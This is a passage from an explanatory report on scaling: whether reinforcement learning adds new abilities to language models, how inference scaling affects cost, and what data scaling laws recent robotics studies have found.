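Success rates on individual problems changed much more than the averages. The base model had solved one CodeContests problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but the copy trained on both mathematics and coding never solved it, because all its programs were too slow. A different model, Gemma 3, never solved a certain BoxNet problem before RL and solved it in 749 of 1,024 attempts afterwards. Gemma's original success rate could have been as high as about 0.3% even though no sampled attempt succeeded, so reweighting could still explain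 the change. But a skill that goes from almost never working to working 73% of the time is effectively new to anyone who uses the model.

To see whether RL had changed the model's strategies, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from both the base 14-billion-parameter model and the version trained with RL. Another language model grouped the answers by their main method. RL narrowed the model's choices, reducing the average number of methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a method that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used binary search, which finds an item by repeatedly halving a sorted list.

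Sixteen answers from the base model are too few to show that a route is new, because a model that uses a route 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not using it in any of them. The share of answers with truly new routes could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 12.7%.

### Combining skills

A cleaner test is to teach a model a few skills and see whether RL can combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that it can, if the model has all the component skills first. The study trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on each skill separately, then used RL on problems that combine them. The model reached 36.9% on the zero-shot test, the study's hardest check of generalisation. Training directly on worked examples of combined problems gave better results on familiar kinds of problem but generalised less well.

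*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) found no such benefit. Its models had learned to write one-step programs, and RL was meant to teach them to write two-step ones. In four versions of the experiment, the models solved at most 1% of the two-step tasks within 64 attempts. Giving partial credit for correct pieces of a program did not help.

One reason for such failures is that the usual algorithm learns nothing when every attempt fails. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) avoided this by giving partial credit first and switching to pass-or-fail rewards later. On families of programming problems that the base model had never solved, performance jumped from failure to mastery, but the new skills did not transfer to problems that needed a fundamentally different approach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026)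 used a teacher's guidance on a few problems at the edge of the model's ability, and Pass@256 improved more consistently than with ordinary RL.

These results show that RL can take a model beyond what its base model solves in practice. But partial credit worked in one study and failed in another, so a developer cannot assume that more RL will produce a missing skill. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that the outcome depends on which component skills the model has and on what prevents it from combining them.

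### What do AI proofs of open problems add?

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős conjectured that, among n points in a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

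The proof uses tools from algebraic number theory, which few people expected to matter here. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, traces the proof's central ideas, in retrospect, to earlier work by several mathematicians. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman says that AI systems can try known methods and also "play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians".

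A model can therefore make an important discovery by combining existing ideas. This weakens the argument that RL must have limited value if it only draws on what a model learned in pretraining. But the discovery doesn't show that RL supplied the ability. The model is internal to OpenAI, so outsiders cannot check whether its base model would have found the same proof in many attempts.

### How much can a pass or a fail teach?

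In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by Oxford Martin AIGI, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that RL is a very inefficient way to learn. During most of pretraining, each token gives a model about 3 bits of new information. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether it succeeded.

The most information that such a result can carry, on average, depends on the success rate p:

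H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A success rate of 50% gives 1 bit of information per attempt, because the result is as uncertain as a coin toss. A rate of 1% gives 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits, because the model nearly always fails, so the result is rarely surprising. The table shows this information per token, averaged over the tokens in an attempt.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Bits per token, if an attempt takes 10,000 tokens | Bits per token, if it takes 1 million |
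|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 0.000008 | 0.00000008 |

Even at the success rate where a reinforcement learning attempt gives the most information, pretraining gives 30,000 times as much per token as an attempt of 10,000 tokens, and 3 million times as much as an attempt of 1 million. This is a particular problem for agents, because their tasks are long. Training a model to be reliable also takes many attempts, because a model that already succeeds 99% of the time learns little from another success.

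Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some information is worth more than other information. Partial credit can also provide more than one bit per attempt. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, expands on the difference in value. Most of the information in pretraining concerns details such as the exact wording of a sentence, while an RL reward concerns only success at the task. The essay notes that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, and that it works better than further training on the model's own successful answers, even though that method provides feedback on every token. Bits per token therefore cannot fully measure how well a method works.

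On this view, RL works well when the base model is already close to the desired behaviour and needs only a few bits of relevant information to reach it, but RL cannot teach a language from scratch. This may also explain why game-playing agents trained from scratch need so much experience and gain so little from very large networks.

Ord expects RL to improve models in the areas developers train them on, but to bring less general improvement than pretraining did. Cheng and colleagues' results partly support this. After RL on mathematics alone, their 14-billion-parameter model improved from 54.3% to 66.1% on a planning test, but fell from 30.9% to 22.7% on a test of tool use and from 66.2% to 59.6% on one of instruction following. In one case, the model made the correct tool call and then spoiled its answer by inventing further steps.

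### Better training or longer thinking?

RL also teaches models to use much longer reasoning, which raises the cost of every answer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord estimated how much of the improvement comes from this longer reasoning, using Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7. Ord plotted the model's accuracy against the number of tokens it used and estimated what it would score if its answers were only as long as the base model's. The difference between that score and the base model's is the gain from training when answer length stays the same, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning.

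| Test | Gain at the same length, in percentage points | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longer workings used up to 30 times as many tokens. The estimates come from one company's models, and Ord had to assume that an earlier Sonnet model was the base. The division also understates the importance of training, since the model could use long workings productively only because of RL. The division is more useful as a guide to costs, because a developer pays for training once but for thinking every time someone uses the model.

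Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), compared the gains from more RL training with the gains from more thinking at run time, using charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. On AIME problems, 100 times as much run-time compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 percentage points at run time but only 16 or 17 in training. At the training rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times as much compute. The o3 chart is consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

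Ord connects these slow returns to the shortage of information in RL, but a constant shortage would not explain them. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute to reach every score, the curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic axis but keep the same slope. The shortage would have to grow during training, which could happen if the model's answers keep getting longer.

A straight run-time curve doesn't show that a model is using its extra time intelligently. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that repeated guessing can produce a similar line when the horizontal axis is logarithmic. On AIME 2024, for example, Cheng and colleagues' base model had a Pass@N of 16%, 32%, 51% and 66% for 1, 4, 16 and 64 attempts. Longer thinking does have a practical advantage over repeated attempts, because it ends in one answer, so nobody has to pick the correct one out of 64.

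At first, developers could scale up RL with little extra compute because it made up such a small share of the total. In an example Ord gives, RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, so a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that these forecasts are too pessimistic. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and the slopes are based on only a handful of points. Better algorithms can also make RL much more efficient. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, models trained with the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as those trained with a standard one. Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often require long reasoning, but adds that RL lets models complete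 some tasks that were previously impossible with any amount of extra run-time compute.

The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls quickly. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to do the same in December, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, though it warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on tests than in real work.

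Higher spending per task may reflect longer tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) proposes measuring an agent's cost as a share of what a person would charge for the same work. Suppose one agent completes a one-hour task for 5% of the human cost, and a later agent completes a ten-hour task for 5%. The later agent costs ten times as much to run but is equally good value. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but its graphs illustrate the idea with invented data. Ord's concern applies if the cost of running agents grows faster than the length of the tasks they complete.

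## What did the first scaling studies in robotics find?

Robots also act step by step, but practising in the physical world is slow, and the data they needed did not already exist. Scaling studies therefore came late to robotics, and most of the early ones studied the effect of data. Between 2022 and early 2025, researchers found that robots succeed more often when they learn from more recordings, and that varied recordings help more than repeated ones. Most of the experiments were too small to show how far these trends continue. Studies with thousands of hours of recordings came later.

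### Why robot data are scarce

Developers of language models could start with text that people had already put online. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, a thousand times as much as GPT-3 was trained on. Robotics has no comparable stock of data, because ordinary text and video do not include the motor commands that produce a movement.

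The usual solution is to record people steering robots by remote control, which is called teleoperation. Each recording takes up a robot and a person's time, so large datasets are expensive. Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work hard to demonstrate, and that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

In *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) converts words and images into time and estimates that large vision-language models, which interpret both, are trained on about 100,000 years of data. A thousand robots recording day and night would need a century to produce that much. The comparison is rough because models learn different things from an hour of reading and an hour of movement.

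### From a recording to a training example

In *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe how they collected training data for a Google model that controls a wheeled robot with one arm. Software chose an instruction, such as "place water bottle upright", and a random arrangement of the scene. An operator standing in view of the robot then carried out the instruction with two virtual-reality remotes, moving a remote to move the robot's hand and using a joystick to drive its base. The team labelled each recording of camera images and commands with its instruction, and trained the model only on successful attempts.

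Each moment in a recording provides a training example, in which the model receives the instruction and the last six camera images and has to predict the operator's next command. A command has eleven parts: seven for the arm and gripper, three for the base, and one that switches between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping. As with Gato, a program sorts the values into bins, and each bin serves as a token. RT-1 has 256 bins for each part, so if the hand could move up to 10 centimetres to either side, each bin would cover about 0.8 millimetres.

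### More recordings or more kinds of task?

The RT-1 team used 13 robots over 17 months to collect about 130,000 demonstrations of 744 instructions in office kitchens. The model had only 35 million parameters because it had to send the robot a command three times a second. It succeeded on 97% of familiar instructions and 76% of new ones, which recombined familiar actions and objects.

The team trained the model on reduced versions of the data to separate the effects of quantity and variety. They limited the number of recordings per task in some versions but kept every task. In another, they dropped the quarter of tasks with the fewest recordings, which removed only 3% of the data. The last column averages success on new instructions, among distracting objects and against new backgrounds.

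| Tasks kept | Recordings kept | Success on familiar tasks | Success in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| 100% | 51% | 71% | 50% |
| 100% | 37% | 55% | 46% |
| 100% | 22% | 59% | 29% |
| 75% | 97% | 86% | 54% |

Removing a quarter of the tasks hurt performance in new situations almost as much as removing half of the recordings. Brohan and colleagues concluded that variety matters more than quantity. Their figures support this only for new situations, since on familiar tasks the model did worse with half the recordings than with three quarters of the tasks. They tested only one narrower dataset and did not fit a scaling law. The rise from 55% to 59% with less data also shows that the measurements were noisy.

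Recordings from a different robot could also add variety. The team mixed in 209,000 successful grasps by another type of arm, which had learned to pick objects out of a bin. Their robot's success at bin-picking rose from 22% to 39%, while its success on its original tasks fell by only two percentage points. A model trained only on the other arm's data never succeeded.

### Borrowing from the web and from other robots

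A robot can also draw on the web indirectly. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) further trained vision-language models on a mixture of web data and the RT-1 recordings. They wrote each command as a string of numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", so the model could produce it as text. A program then turned the numbers back into a movement.

RT-2 was no better than RT-1 on familiar tasks, but with new objects, backgrounds and surroundings it succeeded 62% of the time on average, compared with 32% for RT-1. Increasing the model's size from 5 billion to 55 billion parameters raised its score on these tests from 44% to 63%, though two sizes are too few to fit a scaling law. A 5-billion-parameter model that had not first been trained on web data scored only 9%.

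The robot learned about objects and words from web data, but not how to move. It could follow a command to push a can onto a picture of a heart, which no demonstration had included, but it could not wipe with a towel or fold one. The team attributed these failures to a lack of variety in the recorded skills. More web data would therefore not make up for movements missing from the demonstrations.

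In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. Their experiments used data from nine types of robot arm. They converted every command to the same seven-number format, but the same numbers could still produce different movements on different robots.

Pooling helped most where data were scarce. An RT-1 model trained on the pooled data beat the laboratories' own methods on four of five small datasets. On Google's large dataset, it scored only 73%, compared with 92% for RT-1 trained on that dataset alone. The network was apparently too small to learn from so many robots. A 55-billion-parameter RT-2 model trained on the pooled data scored 91% on the same dataset.

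The larger model also transferred skills between robots. O'Neill and colleagues tested Google's robot on skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings. Success rose from 27.3% without the pooled data to 75.8% with it, and fell to 42.8% when they removed the other robot's dataset. A 5-billion-parameter model with the same pooled data and the same kind of input reached only 14.5%. But pooling did not help the large model with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, where success stayed at about 61%. The team did not test robots that were missing from the training data, and could not predict when pooling would help.

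### Fitting power laws to earlier experiments

Many robotics papers include a small scaling experiment without fitting a curve to it. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers and found 424 such experiments that reported success rates. Of these, 214 had at least three data points, the minimum for fitting the formula

Error rate = (A/D)^α + E

D is the number of demonstrations, A is a constant, and E is the error rate that remains however large D becomes. The same formula is used for model size and compute. The table gives the average exponents and the median R², the share of variation in the results that a formula explains. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

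| Input | Experiments averaged | Mean exponent | R² of power law | R² of straight line | Median range of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | 0.276 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 10 times |
| Model size | 34 | 0.246 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 10.3 times |
| Compute | 24 | 0.141 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 50 times |

At the median exponents, which are somewhat lower than the means, halving the reducible part of the error takes about 24 times as much data, a model 56 times as large, or 736 times as much compute. All the compute results come from a single paper.

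The high R² is weaker evidence for a power law than it seems. The power law has three adjustable constants, one more than the straight line, so it can exactly match three points on a flattening curve. Other curves that flatten out could do the same. Some of the fitted constants are also impossible. In one experiment the power law has an R² of 0.97 but an E of −45%, which implies a negative failure rate with enough data.

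The narrow range of inputs adds to the problem, because at the mean exponent, ten times as much data removes just under half of the reducible error, which is too little to tell rival formulas apart. The averages also include only exponents between 0 and 1, so they leave out any experiment in which more data made the robot perform worse.

Sartor and Thompson base their conclusion that robots improve notably faster with scale than language models do on a comparison with early exponents for text, which describe total loss. For reducible loss, the compute exponent for text is about 0.17, slightly higher than their 0.141 for robots. Even that comparison is loose, because the text exponent describes prediction errors and the robot exponent describes failed tasks.

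Their more informative finding is that error fell more slowly with added data on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. The mean data exponent was 0.389 for familiar tasks and 0.155 for unfamiliar ones, so halving the reducible error would take about 6 times as much data for familiar tasks and almost 90 times as much for unfamiliar ones. Reliability was also far below what a factory or home would need. The best success rates from each experiment averaged 67%, while many practical uses require more than 99%.

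### Power laws in places and objects

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed the experiments in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* specifically to measure scaling. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot. They recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper fitted with a camera, which let them record in many places without moving a robot. Software calculated the gripper's path from the video, and about 90% of the recordings were usable.

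They studied two tasks in depth. In one, the robot picks up a bottle, tilts it over a mug and puts it on a coaster. In the other, it places a computer mouse on a mouse pad. For each task they recorded demonstrations with 32 sets of objects in one place, one set of objects in 32 places, and a different set of objects in each of 32 places. They then trained separate models on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these object sets, places or pairs of the two, with different numbers of demonstrations.

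Each model faced places or objects that were not in its training data. Testers gave up to three points for each step of the task without knowing which model was controlling the robot, and the team divided the total by the maximum to get a score S between 0 and 1. The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

1 − S = βx^(−α)

Here x is the number of training objects, places, or places with their own objects, and β is a constant.

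| What varied in training | Exponent for pouring | Exponent for placing the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Places | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Places and objects together | 0.58 | 0.68 |

When places and objects varied together, each doubling therefore removed about a third of the shortfall or slightly more. Generalizing to new places was harder than generalizing to new objects. Training on eight objects was enough to score about 0.8 on both tasks, while training in eight places gave 0.69 on the pouring task and 0.60 on the mouse task.

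Performance did not follow a clear power law in the number of repeated demonstrations. The next table compares models trained on about 450 demonstrations in total with models trained on all the demonstrations from the same places, usually a little over 110 per place. Each place had its own objects.

| Training places | Pouring, about 450 in total | Pouring, all demonstrations | Mouse, about 450 in total | Mouse, all demonstrations |
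|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Spreading 450 demonstrations over 32 places instead of 4 raised the score by 0.18 for pouring and 0.46 for the mouse task. Collecting eight times as many demonstrations in the same 32 places added only 0.11 and 0.07. Lin and colleagues found that about 50 demonstrations per place were enough for tasks of this difficulty. These results also make Sartor and Thompson's average data exponent hard to interpret, because the value of another thousand demonstrations depends on whether they show anything new.

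The team then applied their advice to two further tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. In one afternoon, four people collected enough data for both, recording 50 demonstrations of each task in each of 32 places. In eight new places with new objects, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of attempts at the towel and 90% at the charger. The success rates for the original tasks were 85% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse, though in one place the robot completed the pouring task in only 40% of attempts.

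Enlarging the network that interprets the camera images raised the pouring score from 0.66 to 0.90, but enlarging the network that generates the movements did not help. The error in predicting a person's movements also didn't reliably show how well the robot would perform. One training method had a lower prediction error than another but also a lower score, 0.72 compared with 0.90. So while language model developers can rely on loss in pretraining, robotics researchers can't always replace slow physical trials with a loss measured on recordings.

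Lin and colleagues fitted each power law to only six points, too few to estimate how much error would remain however much data they added. Their formula predicts that the robot would score 0.99 on the mouse task with data from 1,191 places, 37 times as many as they used, but they did not test this. If some error is irreducible, the robot might never reach that score. Each model learned only one short task, so the results do not show how much data a robot would need to carry out a task that nobody had demonstrated. The team thought that answering this would require data from thousands of tasks.

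## Did the robotics trend hold with far more data?

Lin and colleagues based their power laws on 32 places and two short tasks. Since November 2025, several companies and universities have run similar studies with thousands of hours of recordings, and in one case a million. Most of the recordings show people at work, because filming a person is cheaper than steering a robot. Wherever researchers varied the amount of data, models trained on more of it predicted movements more accurately, and robots generally succeeded more often too. But each doubling of the data brought a modest gain, and the highest success rates came from combining scale with other methods.

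### Half a million hours from wearable devices

The robotics company Generalist made the first claim of this size in November 2025. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes 270,000 hours of people and devices handling objects in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, with 10,000 more hours arriving each week. The company pretrained models on subsets of different sizes and then trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks. For a given set of tasks, the error in predicting the next action followed

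L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

where D is the number of recorded action sequences used in pretraining, and D_c and α are fitted constants. The announcement's text gives no value for either constant, so a reader cannot work out from it how much data would halve the error. The formula also has no irreducible term, although two people rarely make the same movement in exactly the same way.

Model size also mattered. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving as training continued, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist measured this on one long task left out of training, and it reports compute only as a fraction of what the largest model used. O'Neill and colleagues had already seen a small network struggle to learn from many robots at once.

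Testers compared the models on physical robots without knowing which was which. More pretraining led to more successes, even when each model had only 5.6 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves. The best results, up to 99% success on some tasks, required the full pretraining data plus more than 550 hours of task recordings.

In April 2026, Generalist announced GEN-1, which it trained on more than half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wear. With about one hour of robot data per task, its average success rate was 99%, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without pretraining. Those averages match the three tasks for which the company gives full comparisons:

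| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The average failure rate fell from 36% to 1% while the data roughly doubled. No scaling law in robotics predicts such a large gain from one doubling, so most of the improvement probably came from something other than the added data. Generalist credits more compute, better pretraining, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways of running the model. It also acknowledges that some other tasks did not reach 99% success.

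### Human video as robot data

First-person video is more plentiful than recordings from special devices, but a program usually has to estimate the hand movements from the images. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used 20,854 hours of such video, mostly from everyday places such as shops, workshops and homes. They converted the estimated hand positions into joint angles for a robot hand, so that a model trained to imitate people would learn movements a robot could make.

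They pretrained models on five amounts of video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and measured the prediction error on video they had held back. It followed a log-linear law almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

In the paper's formula, the squared error falls by about 0.002 each time the amount of data, D, doubles. The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative squared error at 20,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. Even then, the predicted error reaches zero at very roughly 3 million hours, so the trend must flatten before that.

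The team then trained each model on five delicate tasks, such as sorting cards and transferring liquid with a syringe. The average completion score, which gives credit for partial success, rose from 0.30 after 1,000 hours of pretraining to 0.71 after 20,000. Zheng, Niu and colleagues conclude that the prediction error is a good guide to robot performance. Their experiment supports this for one kind of model trained on increasing amounts of data, but it cannot show whether comparing the errors of two models trained by different methods would correctly identify the better one.

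An hour of human video can even be more useful for training than an hour of robot recordings. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) pretrained copies of the same model on 100 to 5,000 hours of either human video or robot recordings, then trained every copy on the same 15 robot tasks. On 25 other tasks, the error fell from 0.0234 to 0.0204 with more human video, but stayed near 0.025 with any amount of robot data. On the 15 practised tasks, the two sources worked almost equally well.

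However, an hour of human video is not equivalent to an hour of robot recordings. In this study, 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 separate movement sequences, while 100 hours of robot recordings contained only about 8,000, because remotely controlled robots move slowly and often stand idle. The robot recordings also covered fewer places and objects. In trials on a physical robot, the model pretrained on human video succeeded in 90% of attempts with unfamiliar objects, compared with 0% for a model with neither kind of pretraining. The team did not test the model pretrained on robot data in these trials, so the results don't show which source works better on a physical robot.

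### A million hours

Dyna Robotics (2026) used far more data in August for Dyna-2, a world-action model pretrained on more than a million hours of first-person video. The model learns to predict both the coming video and the movements. The company says robot performance improves "smoothly and predictably" with every added hour. The table shows the main results, taken from a summary on gmagazine of the company's technical report. The robot recordings cover 39 tasks, and the model saw no robot data before the team measured its error on them. For the robot trials, the team trained each model further on at most ten hours of robot data per task.

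| Hours of human video | Error on human movements | Error on robot recordings | Average score on 14 robot tasks | Turning a lockbox key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.180 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.174 | 28% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.117 | 53% | 90% |

The fitted exponents are very small, at 0.018 for the error on human movements and 0.071 for the error on robot recordings. Even with the larger exponent, halving the robot error would take about 17,000 times as much video. The robot error also fell unevenly, with about four fifths of the drop coming between 10,000 and 100,000 hours.

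The average robot score seems to rise more steadily, but most of its last increase came from the lockbox task. If all 14 tasks count equally, the lockbox added about 6 of the 8 points gained between 100,000 and a million hours, and the other 13 tasks improved by only about 2 points on average. The lockbox result is still striking, because the first three rows showed no sign that the robot would soon be able to turn the key.

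Dyna Robotics' press release says success on precise manufacturing work rose from 20% to 80–90%. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, from the newsletter topicqueue, points out that this figure is for a single task. It adds that the company designed, ran and scored its own tests and released neither the model nor the data. Outsiders could attempt a partial replication, since 27 of the 39 prediction tasks come from a public dataset.

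*JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from the Chinese company JD, provides some independent support for the direction of the trend. JD varied the amount of human video from about 5,300 to 53,000 hours, and topicqueue reports that the robot's score kept rising over that range.

Video may also help when nobody has estimated the hand movements in it. When Dyna Robotics added 50,000 hours of unlabelled video to 50,000 labelled hours, the error on robot recordings fell from 0.340 to 0.120. *Ego Guidance* (2026) finds that robots handle unfamiliar tasks better after training with unlabelled video, and better still with more of it. But labels still help. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on the same 1,000 hours of video, either with no movement labels or with labels on about half of it. After the same amount of training, a simulated robot succeeded against new backgrounds in 13.0%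 of attempts without the labels and 34.8% with them.

### Robots in unfamiliar surroundings

For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), Xiaomi collected data as Lin and colleagues had, using hand-held grippers fitted with cameras. It pretrained its final model on over 100,000 hours of this data, but limited compute kept the scaling experiments to between 2,500 and 20,000 hours. The prediction error fell as the data grew, although the team did not fit a formula to it. The team then gave every model the same further training on robot data and tested it on four household tasks, such as putting away shoes, in places that were not in its training data. A 5-billion-parameter model succeeded in 26% of attempts without pretraining, 53% after 2,500 hours of it, 69% after 10,000 and 75% after 20,000.

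An eightfold increase in data cut failures from 47% to 25%. If the failure rate follows a power law, these two points give an exponent of about 0.30, close to the mean of 0.276 that Sartor and Thompson found in much smaller experiments. At that rate, reducing failures to 1% would take about 40,000 times as much data, or 800 million hours. The extrapolation is crude, but it shows why a company that needs 99% reliability looks for ways to improve besides collecting more recordings.

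Xiaomi's model is much weaker on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for robots with two arms. It completed 13.93% of attempts, which was still the best result in Xiaomi's comparison. The next model completed 8.80%. The success rate of Xiaomi's model was 23.67% on tasks with many steps, but only 6.56% on tasks that required memory and 3.58% on open-ended instructions. More recordings alone would probably not fix the low memory score, because the model received no earlier images during this test. In November, Ma, Li and colleagues listed a newer model, DM0.5, at about 18% overall and 47% on memory tasks.

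Figure, which makes humanoid robots, claimed its own scaling law in September 2026 with a model called Helix 2.5. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark), describes two tests. In one, Figure pretrained four models, doubling the amount of recorded human behaviour each time. The error in predicting the robot's next action fell with each doubling, and a curve fitted to the first three models' errors predicted the fourth's very closely.

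In the other test, Figure had its robot make beds, fold towels and tidy toys in 30 rented homes. The company had trained the model on these three tasks, but not in these homes or with these objects.

| Task | Successes in 140 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | 94 | 67% |
| Folding four towels | 87 | 62% |
| Putting away 13 to 15 toys | 56 | 40% |

Overall, the robot succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with about 9% without pretraining on human behaviour. Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, replied that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid robots, argued that the results prove imitation learning does not generalise at all.

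Ensslen's conclusion goes too far, because a robot that couldn't generalise would not have made 94 beds in homes it had never entered. But the results don't show that more data will raise the success rate from 56% to 90%. Figure tested its scaling law on prediction error, and its tests in homes compared only a pretrained model with one without pretraining. Its forecast covered only one further doubling.

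### Why prediction error and success can differ

Researchers measure prediction error on recordings in which a person has done everything well up to that moment. When the model controls a robot, its own commands determine what the camera records next. If the robot reaches slightly too far left and knocks a cup, the next image shows a tilted cup, which few demonstrations include. The model's next command is then likely to be worse, and the mistakes can build up.

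The average error also counts every moment equally. A two-millimetre error is harmless while an arm crosses an empty table, but it can ruin an attempt to put a key in a lock. If a person could pass an obstacle on either side, a model can lower its squared error by predicting a path between the two, straight into the obstacle. For GEN-0, Generalist therefore also measured whether a model's actions stayed close to ones a person might choose. Models that did well on both measures tended to learn best from further demonstrations.

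In several of the new results, prediction error was a poor guide to how much a model improved on robots. In Xiaomi's experiments, model size affected prediction error less than the amount of data did, yet going from 2 to 10 billion parameters raised success by 18 points, nearly as much as the 22 points from eight times the data. When Dyna Robotics added unlabelled video, the error on robot recordings fell by about two thirds while the error on human movements rose slightly, so a developer who tracked only the error on human movements would have concluded that the extra video was useless.

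The table lists the studies in order of publication and shows which ones measured more than prediction error. It leaves out GEN-1 because the company did not report a range of data sizes.

| Study | Pretraining data | Range tested | What the trend describes | Result on physical robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0 | People and devices handling objects | Subsets of 270,000 hours | Error in next action (power law) | Success rose with more data |
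| EgoScale | First-person video | 1,000 to 20,000 hours | Error on human movements (log-linear) | Completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 |
| HumanScale | First-person video or robot recordings | 100 to 5,000 hours | Error on robot recordings (log-linear for human video) | 90% with human video, 0% without pretraining |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Hand-held grippers | 2,500 to 20,000 hours; 2 to 10 billion parameters | No formula | Success rose from 53% to 75% with more data |
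| Dyna-2 | First-person video | 1,000 to 1 million hours | Error on human and robot movements (power laws) | Average score rose from 20% to 53% |
| Helix 2.5 | Recorded human behaviour | 1 to 8 times a starting amount | Error in next robot action | 56% with pretraining, 9% without |
| Open-HumanWAM | First-person video | 100 to 50,000 hours | Success in simulation (log-linear) | 67.5% with pretraining, 2.5% without |

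*Open-HumanWAM* avoids the problem by fitting its scaling law directly to success. Ma, Li and colleagues pretrained models on human video, trained each model on 50 simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations per task, and then let it control the simulated robot. The demonstrations all had the same plain background, but the team changed the background in some tests and also varied the lighting, clutter and table height in others.

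| Hours of human video | Success with new backgrounds | Success with everything varied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 | 73.2% | 42.9% |

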